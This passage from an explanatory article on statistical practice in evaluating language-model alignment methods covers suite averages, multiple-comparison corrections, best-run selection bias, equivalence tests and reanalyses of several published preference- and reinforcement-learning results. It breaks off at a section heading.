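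Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as the truth. Random mistakes by the annotators widen the interval without shifting it, but any preference they share becomes part of what is estimated. When one of two answers was clearly longer, AlpacaEval's annotators chose it 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the GPT-4 judge, and according to the documentation they often favoured style over factual accuracy. With labels from such annotators, the corrected 51% estimates how often they would prefer A's answers. If they reward length almost as much as the judge does, that estimate will keep most of the length bias.

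## Averages over a suite and comparisons among many methods

Most papers on alignment methods report scores on a suite, or set, of benchmarks along with their average, and many compare a dozen methods this way. The average needs its own standard error, and each additional method or benchmark makes it more likely that some difference will be significant by chance.

### What the average estimates

An average can give every benchmark the same weight or every question the same weight. The choice matters a great deal when benchmarks differ in size. The first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, averaged six benchmarks, whose sizes appear in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026):

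| Benchmark | Questions | Weight if benchmarks count equally | Weight if questions count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 16.7% | 49.0% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 16.7% | 4.6% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 16.7% | 2.9% |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so of the benchmarks here, it probably matters most for alignment. If every question had equal weight, it would hardly affect the result. Researchers usually give each benchmark equal weight instead, but the result then depends on how the suite's makers divided the material. A suite with three mathematics benchmarks and one safety benchmark gives mathematics three times the weight of safety.

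Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an average that gives each category of benchmarks equal weight. The alignment team first rescaled every score *s* to (s − f)/(h − f), where *f* is the score of a model it wanted to match and *h* is the score of a stronger model. It then averaged the benchmarks within each category, such as safety or instruction following, and averaged the categories. Rescaling also changes the weights. If the two reference scores are 5 points apart on one benchmark and 40 points apart on another, a one-point difference on the first counts eight times as much as on the second, even if that difference is noise.

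Rescaling can reverse a ranking. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reanalysed a suite of 19 image tasks. The top two models averaged 68.0% and 67.6% on the original scale, but 88.4 and 89.5 after rescaling.

A paper that reports only a suite average can also miss a change in one of the average's components. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and tested seven dimensions of alignment in a preliminary run. The overall score did not change, although the model had become clearly more self-interested.

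### The standard error of a suite average

Suppose the suite has G benchmarks, and write d_g for the difference between two methods' checkpoints on benchmark *g* and SE_g for its paired standard error. If the claim concerns these G benchmarks with equal weight, the estimate and its standard error are

average difference = (1/G) Σ d_g

SE = (1/G) √(Σ SE_g²)

Take three benchmarks, the first of which is the 500-question example:

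| Benchmark | Difference | Standard error | Squared error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | 1.7 | 2.89 | 56% |
| 2 | +1.0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 16% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 28% |
| Average | +1.2 | 0.76 | | |

The squared standard errors of the three differences add up to 5.14, so the standard error of their average is √5.14 / 3 = 0.76 points. The average lead of 1.2 points is not significant (*z* = 1.5, p = 0.12, 95% interval −0.3 to 2.6 points), but it is a more precise estimate than any of the three differences alone.

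The formula adds the variances as if the errors on different benchmarks were unrelated. That is reasonable for question noise and answer noise, since each benchmark has its own questions, but not for noise from the training seed, because a lucky run may do well on several benchmarks at once. A team with several runs per method can avoid the problem by computing one suite average for each run and applying the Welch test to those averages.

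In an equal-weight average, the least precise benchmark contributes the most error. If variances per question are similar, a benchmark with a tenth as many questions as another contributes ten times the variance. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this on five fine-tuned versions of one small model. In an average of GSM8K and MMLU, GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the variance. Adding MMLU questions would therefore barely improve that average's precision.

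Longjohn and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. Models A and B score the same on tasks with 10,000 and 20,000 questions, but B leads by 7.5 points on a third task with 200. B's average lead across the three tasks is 2.5 points, with a bootstrap interval of about −1.0 to 5.9. The 200-question task accounts for about 97% of the variance in that average, so the other 30,000 questions have little effect on the interval's width.

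Weighting each benchmark's difference by 1/SE_g² gives noisy benchmarks less weight, but it also changes which average is being estimated. With the three differences in the worked example, it lowers the standard error from 0.76 to 0.66 and changes the estimate from 1.2 to 0.8 points, because the second benchmark now has more than half of the weight. An analyst who prefers these weights should choose them before seeing which method they favour.

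### Benchmarks as a sample of tasks

The standard error of 0.76 treats the three benchmarks as the whole subject of the claim. A paper might instead claim that its method helps on tasks *like* these, including ones that nobody tested. The three differences are then a sample of three, and their spread supplies the standard error:

SE = (standard deviation of the d_g) / √G = 1.76 / √3 = 1.01

With three benchmarks, the *t* distribution has two degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.30. The 95% interval is −3.2 to 5.5 points, nearly three times as wide as before. Adding questions to the same three benchmarks would not make it narrow, because the uncertainty comes mainly from using only three tasks to estimate performance on others.

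The wider interval also assumes that the benchmarks were sampled at random, which is no more realistic than assuming the same of single questions. Benchmarks enter a suite because they are popular or cheap to run, or because the method's developers expected it to do well on them. For most papers it seems better to use the fixed-benchmark interval, name the benchmarks in the claim, and report the difference on each benchmark so that readers can see how much the differences vary.

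### Bootstraps and mixed models

The bootstrap handles averages that involve categories, rescaling or F1 scores without a new formula. The analyst draws paired resamples within each benchmark and recomputes the whole average each time. Reflection AI did this 10,000 times, keeping all attempts at a task together and holding the reference scores fixed. It reports that the resulting intervals leave out variation between training runs, systematic grading errors and uncertainty in the reference scores. The intervals therefore support claims about checkpoints.

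Resampling the benchmarks themselves would match the wider claim about tasks in general, but resampling three benchmarks works as badly as resampling three training runs.

NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) proposes generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the question

where the easiness values are random draws from a normal distribution. All models contribute to the estimate of how easy each question is. NIST applied the approach to 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gave much the same accuracies as ordinary averages, with narrower intervals for accuracy on new questions of the same kind. The gain in precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the normal distribution, which the analyst should check. The estimates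 of easiness are useful in themselves because they can point to faulty questions.

For a suite, the analyst can add terms to the logistic regression so that the difference between methods can vary by benchmark. The regression measures differences in log-odds, and on that scale a rise from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. An analyst who reports an average gain in percentage points should therefore convert the results back to percentages before averaging.

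A Bayesian version of these models also needs prior distributions, which can determine the result when there are few questions. Longjohn and colleagues reanalysed their three-task example with a Bayesian model and found B better by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Almost all of this apparent advantage came from the priors. The prior for B was centred on 52.5% accuracy and the prior for A on 50%, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions. If A's prior had been used for both, B's average lead would have been about 0.1 points.

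### Why counting wins is a weak test

Many papers summarise a suite by reporting how many benchmarks the new method wins, such as four of five. This amounts to a sign test with benchmarks in place of questions. If the methods are equally good, a given method wins at least two of three benchmarks half the time. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, even winning every benchmark is not significant with fewer than six benchmarks, and with ten a method has to win at least nine.

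The count also ignores the size of each lead, so a win by 0.1 cancels a loss by 5. Average ranks have the same weakness. In Longjohn and colleagues' image suite, a model called Rotation had the lowest average accuracy of the six they examined most closely, 60.4% against at least 65.1% for the others, but the third-best average rank. It did well on many tasks and very badly on others. Someone choosing a model for one of its good tasks would want to know that, but the average rank doesn't show how badly it did on the other tasks.

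### Many methods, many tests

If two methods are equally good, a test at the 0.05 level still has a 5% chance of finding a difference. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%

Li's 19 comparisons with plain DPO were not independent, because an unlucky set of DPO runs would make all 19 variants look good. If every method's score is equally noisy, the shared baseline lowers the chance of at least one false positive to about 41%, still far above 5%.

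There are three standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Each takes the *m* p-values from a family of tests and produces adjusted p-values, which the analyst compares with 0.05 as usual.

- Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by *m*.
- Holm sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by *m*, the next by m − 1, and so on. An adjusted value that comes out below the one before it is raised to match.
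- Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies the *i*-th smallest by m/i. Working back from the largest, any adjusted value above the one after it is lowered to match.

Suppose a paper compares six variants with one baseline:

| Variant | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.016 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
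| D | 0.030 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| E | 0.046 | 0.276 | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| F | 0.400 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Significant at 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of *any* false positive in the family at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm never yields fewer significant differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except for its simple intervals, which with 19 comparisons extend 3.0 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5% for independent tests and for many positively related ones.

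*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested the corrections on datasets with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni, while Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects but with much lower precision. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a team screening 20 variants to decide which deserve more training runs. Claiming that a particular method is the winner requires Holm or an equally strict correction. Bonferroni, for example, raises ORPO's p-value against plain DPO from 0.013 to 0.25.

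Equal Holm-adjusted p-values don't necessarily mean equal evidence. In Chandrahas's analysis of MMLU scores, all three non-significant gaps have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Holm's method doesn't let adjusted p-values decrease as the raw p-values increase, so the value for one gap was carried over to the other two.

Stricter significance thresholds require more questions. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number by 2.11. Some of this increase is avoidable, because comparisons on the same questions overlap and Bonferroni does not account for that. The Romano-Wolf procedure resamples all comparisons together, records the largest test statistic each time, and sets its thresholds from those maxima. Arawjo recommends it when there are at least 30 questions.

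The harder decision is which comparisons to correct together as a family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes 27 comparisons for each of two systems and corrects each set of 27 separately, so adding the second system left the first one's results unchanged. That is defensible if the two sets answer different questions, but the chance of at least one false positive across both sets is then close to 10%. Kotawala declares the families before looking at any p-values. A typical methods paper can do well by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new method against the strongest baseline on the suite average. That test needs no correction, and Holm's method can correct the comparisons on separate benchmarks and against other baselines.

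### Reporting the best run

A correction for multiple comparisons can only account for the tests that somebody reports. Developers also choose among checkpoints, seeds and settings. If they choose by benchmark score, the winner's score is too high on average, because luck on those particular questions helped it win.

For K equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected excess of the best score is

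inflation = σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

where σ is the standard deviation of each candidate's error and the Z's are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Candidates that answer the same questions share some luck, which doesn't affect who wins. The relevant σ is therefore the paired standard error divided by √2. In the 500-question example this is 1.73 / √2 = 1.22 points.

| Candidates K | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
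|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum of K standard normal draws | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |
| Inflation in points | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Suppose the developers of a new method try 20 settings on the test set and report the best, run the baseline once with its defaults, and all 21 checkpoints are equally good. The new method will lead by 2.3 points on average, and it will be significantly better in an ordinary paired test about 21% of the time, instead of 2.5%. Tuning also finds settings that really are better, but the baseline might have gained as much from the same effort, so the comparison measures tuning along with the method. Giving both methods the same number of trials removes most of the problem.

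Choosing the best of several seeds adds further selection bias. With a training-seed standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs scores about 2.2 points above the method's average. About 60% of this gain would remain on new questions, because the chosen checkpoint really is better than the others. But none of the gain is due to the method, so someone who trains the method again shouldn't expect it.

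The direction of the bias depends on which of the compared methods was selected for its score. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers an update to a checkpoint that had already been selected for its score on the same questions. This selection inflates the old checkpoint's score, so the measured gain is too small and false claims of improvement become rarer.

Public leaderboards show the effect on a larger scale. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where two tied for first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks, ranked the models on those, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling for the smaller sample, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points, though this comparison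 is rough because the previous record was inflated too. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, correcting for the inflation reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

Developers sometimes don't report the candidates they discard. According to work that Messing cites, Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the top scorer. Messing estimates that, at a typical number of votes, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 10 points on the Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess) with human voters, and 41 with a single judge model and prompt. A 41-point advantage corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts the 41-point gain to 7.

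Picking the best of 27 variants inflates a score less when the variants' scores are more correlated. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on that correlation. Adjusting for hidden variants hardly matters for most claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard, because 391 of the 394 claims that one model beats the next in the ranking lacked statistical support even without this adjustment.

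The remedy is to choose on one set of questions and report results on another. If there is no development set, a team can split the benchmark, select on one half and test once on the other, though this makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Kaplan's study shows why using separate questions is worth the larger error. He picked self-interest for closer study because it had shown one of the clearest shifts in the preliminary run, about 18 points, and then wrote new questions for it. On the new questions, the shift was 12 points, which was still large but a third smaller.

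### Showing that two methods perform equally well

The suite average of 1.2 points was not significant, but this doesn't show that the methods are equal, since the interval extends to 2.6 points. A claim of equality needs the two one-sided tests mentioned earlier, with a margin *m* equal to the largest difference that would not matter in practice. With *d* for the measured difference, both of these must hold:

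(d + m) / SE > 1.645, which rules out a loss of *m* or more

(m − d) / SE > 1.645, which rules out a gain of *m* or more

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, to lie entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level.

Suppose a team wants to show that safety training left mathematics scores intact, and fixes a margin of 2 points before testing. The score falls by 0.4 points with a paired standard error of 0.8. The observed change is 2.0 standard errors from a 2-point loss and 3.0 from a 2-point gain. The one-sided p-values are 0.023 and 0.001, and the equivalence test uses the larger. The 90% interval, −1.7 to 0.9, lies within 2 points of zero, so the team can claim equivalence at that margin. With a margin of 1.5 points, the first ratio would be 1.4 and the claim would fail. A team that chooses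 the margin after seeing the interval can always find one that works, so it matters when the margin was chosen. If only a loss would be a concern, the test against a 2-point loss is enough.

For the suite average, the 90% interval is −0.1 to 2.4. The methods are neither significantly different nor equivalent within 2 points, so the data are inconclusive. On a very large benchmark, a difference can pass both tests. For example, a lead of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.2 is significant and also equivalent to zero within a margin of 1 point.

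The formula given earlier, 6.2 × q / m² questions for a disagreement rate *q* and margin *m*, gives each one-sided test 80% power. Showing equivalence requires both tests to succeed, which happens only 60% of the time when the true difference is zero. Raising this to 80% requires a factor of about 8.6 instead of 6.2. With 12% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the requirement rises from 1,855 questions to about 2,570.

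A claim of equivalence also applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on data in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's rate of aligned answers on the self-interest questions was within 3 points of the rate for a model trained on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off it was 30 points lower. Kaplan used 5 points as his reference for "no effect" but states that he had not fixed this value before the measurements. In several other comparisons, his 30 questions (each in six wordings) could not rule out a shift of 5 points, and he reports only that he detected no change.

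### Software

Chandrahas's Python library, evalci, takes a table with one row per question and model. One function compares every pair of models, separately for each benchmark if desired, and applies the Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. Arawjo's evalstats chooses tests, intervals and corrections automatically and groups methods that are statistically tied. Users can adjust its confidence level, so it can produce the 90% interval for an equivalence test between two methods.

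The Python package statsmodels includes all three corrections, and the R package lme4 fits mixed models. HiBayES, from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian versions of these models to nested data, such as repeated answers within questions within subject areas. Computing a suite average and its standard error takes a few lines of code. The analyst still has to supply the number of settings, seeds and checkpoints that the developers tried, because a results file usually contains only the ones they kept.

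## How often papers test their differences, and what retests found

Readers can apply statistical tests to published results only if papers report more than averages. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover papers proposing alignment methods, but several groups have retested such methods under common conditions. Many small leads did not replicate, while some larger differences did.

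### How many papers report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". This left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini screened these and kept 522, which 29 experts then read and narrowed to 445. For each paper, one reviewer noted which statistics it used to combine and compare scores. A second reviewer sorted the notes into categories, and the first checked the sorting.

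The 16.0% includes papers that only show error bars, so the share that ran a significance test is probably lower. The figure's accuracy is hard to judge. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on 68% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.52, which indicates moderate agreement beyond chance, but the published agreement figures don't cover the question about statistics. If reviewers overlooked error bars in appendices, 16.0% is too low. Random mistakes would make it too high, because most papers were in the group without statistics. For example, if reviewers misclassified a tenth of each group, the true share would be 7.5%.

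The count doesn't apply to papers on alignment methods, because Bean and colleagues excluded papers that develop a technique and report improvements on existing benchmarks. A missing test arguably matters more in those papers, because their main claim is a difference between scores. The review also leaves out company reports that weren't published at a conference and everything published after 2024.

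Most of the 14 methods papers that Card and colleagues examined in 2020 reported no significance test, but that sample is too small and too old to describe current practice.

The review also found that only 17.1% of the papers drew even some of their questions at random, although a confidence interval for a model's skill assumes random sampling.

Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of questions, justify it with a power calculation and give uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. They accept that confidence intervals may sometimes take too many resources. That is a fair reason not to repeat the training, but calculating an interval for question noise takes almost no extra work, because researchers already have each question's score.

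### A lead of 0.55 points

A recent paper shows how much a reader can work out when some of these numbers are missing. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that if DPO's frozen reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, the trained model can improve on the reference model and still favour that answer. Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires an additional margin between the two answers. The setting γ controls the size of this margin, and CPO with γ = 0 is identical to DPO.

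They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with CPO and compared it with nine older methods. These are the results for CPO and its two main competitors:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.60 | 25.09 | 28.9 (27.2 to 30.4) |
| SimPO | 23.48 | 25.91 | 30.0 (27.3 to 32.3) |
| CPO | 25.15 | 26.57 | 32.6 (30.7 to 35.0) |

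CPO has the highest score in every column, and the paper describes it as the new state of the art. In the first column it leads DPO by 0.55 points, which is between four and five wins on 805 instructions.

The paper gives no errors for the AlpacaEval scores, but other papers help. In the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues, models with win rates near 25% have a standard error of about 1.3 points, more than twice CPO's lead. The standard error of the difference depends on how strongly the two models' marks are correlated, which the published averages don't reveal. The table tries several values:

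| Correlation between the marks | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for CPO's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | −3.1 to 4.2 |
| 0.5 (Wang's rule) | 1.3 | −2.0 to 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.0 to 1.1 |

The lead becomes significant only at a correlation of about 0.98. The two checkpoints come from the same starting model and training data, so their correlation may well exceed the 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic found between frontier models. But a correlation of 0.98 would require them to win and lose on almost the same instructions. Using the marks for each instruction would narrow the interval, perhaps enough to rule out a lead of more than 2 points, but would probably not make this lead significant.

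Even a significant result would apply only to these two checkpoints, because the table has one score per method. Cho and colleagues measured how much scores on the same benchmark vary between training runs. Given that variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about three times CPO's lead.

The choice of γ is another source of doubt. Yang and colleagues tried seven values, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because the original judge was no longer available. For γ = 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the win rates were 27.1, 28.4, 26.3, 26.1 and 27.5%. These show no trend, and their standard deviation of 0.9 points is what noise alone would produce if all five settings were equally good. The main experiments use 0.25, the setting with the highest score. If Yang and colleagues chose it for its AlpacaEval score, the expected inflation is about 1.1 points,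 twice the lead over DPO.

The paper's other results are stronger. On Arena-Hard, CPO leads DPO by 3.7 points. Dividing half the width of each 90% interval by 1.645 gives standard errors of 1.3 and 1.0, so the unpaired standard error of the difference is 1.6. The lead over DPO is therefore significant (*z* = 2.3, p = 0.02), but CPO's 2.6-point lead over SimPO is not significant (*z* = 1.3). If training runs vary as much on Arena-Hard as on AlpacaEval, the lead over DPO is no longer significant either (*z* = 1.6).

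The most convincing experiment tests the weakness CPO is meant to fix. Yang and colleagues first trained the starting model on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40% of the data, then applied DPO and CPO to the rest. CPO's win rate was higher by 5.7, 7.9 and 5.1 points respectively. Each lead is at least 2.7 standard errors, even if the models' scores are independent, and each comes from a separate pair of training runs. The paper gives good evidence that CPO helps when the starting model has learned to prefer bad answers, but little evidence that it beats DPO when the starting model is ordinary.

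### Preference losses tuned under one protocol

A new method can also outscore the baselines because its developers tuned it more carefully. Gorbatovski and colleagues reduced this problem by training models with eight methods on the same data and in the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning on conversations followed by preference training on answer pairs. For each method, they searched a grid of learning rates and values of β, which controls how strongly the preferences affect the model. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

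The shared protocol changed some results more than the choice of method did. ORPO normally combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%, 8.6 points below DPO's 23.4%. When ORPO's preference training followed a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning, its win rate was 24.1%.

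The eight methods fall into two groups. The loss of a pairwise method depends only on the gap between the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. A pointwise method pushes the first score up and the second one down separately. The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Loss | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 8 billion, average of the three best settings |
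|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

At 3 billion parameters, all eight scores are within 1.1 points of each other. Their standard errors are around half a point, so the confidence intervals overlap and the scores don't support a ranking.

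At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one. The smallest gap between the groups is 3.6 points, about three standard errors even without pairing. Within the pairwise group, the scores differ by at most 1.4 points, which is too little to tell which method is best.

Gorbatovski and colleagues check the difference between the groups with a permutation test that treats the eight methods as the data:

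1. Subtract the average score of the four pointwise methods from that of the four pairwise ones. At 8 billion, the difference is 5.1 points.
2. Divide the eight scores into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70.
3. The one-sided p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one.

At 8 billion parameters, the real division has the largest difference, so p is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value the test can produce. A half-point gap between the groups would have given the same p, as long as no pointwise method scored higher than a pairwise one. A two-sided test could not give a p below 0.029.

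The p-value was 0.014 on all four scores tested, but these results are not independent because they come from the same eight checkpoints. At 3 billion parameters, the p-values were 0.014 on two scores and 0.057 and 0.44 on the other two.

The published errors omit variation between training runs, because each setting was trained only once. They also omit the effect of choosing the best setting by its score on the reported benchmark. Neither omission seems able to explain the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods at 8 billion parameters. Selection favoured the pointwise methods, which scored lower, because their published grids had 24 to 36 settings, compared with 7 to 24 for the pairwise methods. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across training seeds, the difference between two averages of four methods has a standard error of only 1.1 points. The same seed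 variation could easily account for the order of the four pairwise methods.

The two groups separated in the same way on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On mathematics problems graded by a program rather than a judge, the pairwise methods averaged 31.5 to 32.8% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the pointwise methods averaged 30.8 to 31.0%. With the 7-billion version, the groups overlapped. Gorbatovski and colleagues also wrote two other losses in both forms, and the pairwise form did better at both sizes, by margins ranging from 0.2 to more than 2 points.

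Several length-controlled win rates in the Mistral results have a stated standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.15 points, compared with about 0.8 for the Llama model on the same 805 instructions. These Mistral values are implausibly small for noise from the choice of questions, so they aren't reliable for testing a difference.

### Reinforcement learning gains, measured again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models trained to solve mathematics problems, without retraining them. They used the same hardware, software and answer extraction for every model, but chose sampling settings to suit each one. They averaged scores over ten sets of answers on the smallest benchmarks and three on the others.

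Single runs were very unreliable on small benchmarks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The paper's text reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across 20 answer seeds. The upper end can't be right for AIME if the answers are independent, because a score on 30 right-or-wrong problems then has a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The 15 points may be the gap between the best and worst runs, which is typically 3.7 standard deviations for 20 runs. The paper's main results show standard deviations of up to 8.9 points on AIME 2024 and mostly below 2 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

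Scores also depend on the evaluation setup. Changing the temperature shifted average scores by up to 15 points. One model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Across five computer clusters, one model's scores differed by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6.

Hardware probably explains only part of those last differences. An average of ten runs on AIME has a standard error of about 2 points, so five such averages would typically span 4 or 5 points even on identical machines. The rounding experiments by Yuan and colleagues are better evidence that hardware affects scores.

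Hochlehnert and colleagues compared models that different groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had itself been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the retest, the three Open-RS models differed from the starting model by less than a point on average.

The table gives five models' gains in points. The standard errors are calculated from the published standard deviations and cover only answer noise.

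| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 (standard error) | Gain on AIME 2025 (standard error) | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.4 (2.4) | 0.6 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) | 1.9 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) | 3.1 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) | 4.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) | 4.6 |

The paper concludes that most of these methods bring no meaningful improvement, and illustrates this with gains on AIME 2024 that lie within the spread of the starting model's scores. That comparison is too strict because it sets an average of several runs against the spread of single runs. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. By the standard errors in the table, STILL-3, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR solve more of the 30 problems than the starting model.

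It is less certain whether they are better at problems of this kind. If a model's true gain varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, testing on only 30 problems adds a standard error of 3.7 points. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 is then less than two standard errors.

Hochlehnert and colleagues name DeepScaleR as the one exception with robust gains. They suspect that FastCuRL is overfitted to older benchmarks, because its gain was smaller on AIME 2025. But the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 points is only one standard error, and FastCuRL and DeepScaleR have almost the same average gain over six benchmarks. LIMR, which started from a different model, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, a clearer case of a gain that did not carry over.

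Reinforcement learning had much larger effects on base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The Oat-Zero method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, while the developers' own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner-Zero did better than the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, Minerva, it scored 31.6% against 34.9%.

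Supervised fine-tuning on written-out solutions also produced large gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model. But OpenThinker learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, so comparing it with models trained by reinforcement learning mixes the effect of the method with that of the data, and doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is the better method.

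### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, directly compared reinforcement learning and preference methods, 17 algorithms by their count. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times, searching 27 combinations of settings for each algorithm. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers. A 7-billion-parameter judge compared the best version of each model with the supervised starting model on 200 prompts.

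These are the win rates of the five algorithms that the paper calls consistently best, and of PPO. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and the version shown here uses a baseline. In best-of-N cloning, the model learns to imitate the best of several answers it generated.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
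| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% has a 95% interval of about ±6.4 points, so the table does not reliably rank the top methods. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries is borderline significant at best, and the two are level on the other task. IPO doesn't belong among the consistently best algorithms, because it was no better than the starting model on the second task.

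PPO trails REINFORCE with a baseline by 11 and 10 points, and the average gap is about three standard errors even if the marks are unrelated. The gap would no longer be significant after a correction for all possible pairs in the study. But Spangher and colleagues began with an earlier paper's argument that simpler algorithms outperform PPO, so it is reasonable to treat this comparison as planned in advance. They also cite contrary evidence from the Tulu experiments, in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks.

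The judge adds further uncertainty. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If it made mistakes at random on the other 30% of prompts, no model's expected win rate could exceed 70%. GRPO's 75% win rate could still arise by chance, but only if its answers were better on almost every prompt. The judge may instead be more accurate on these comparisons than in general, or it may favour some trait that GRPO training produces.

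### Where the retests agree

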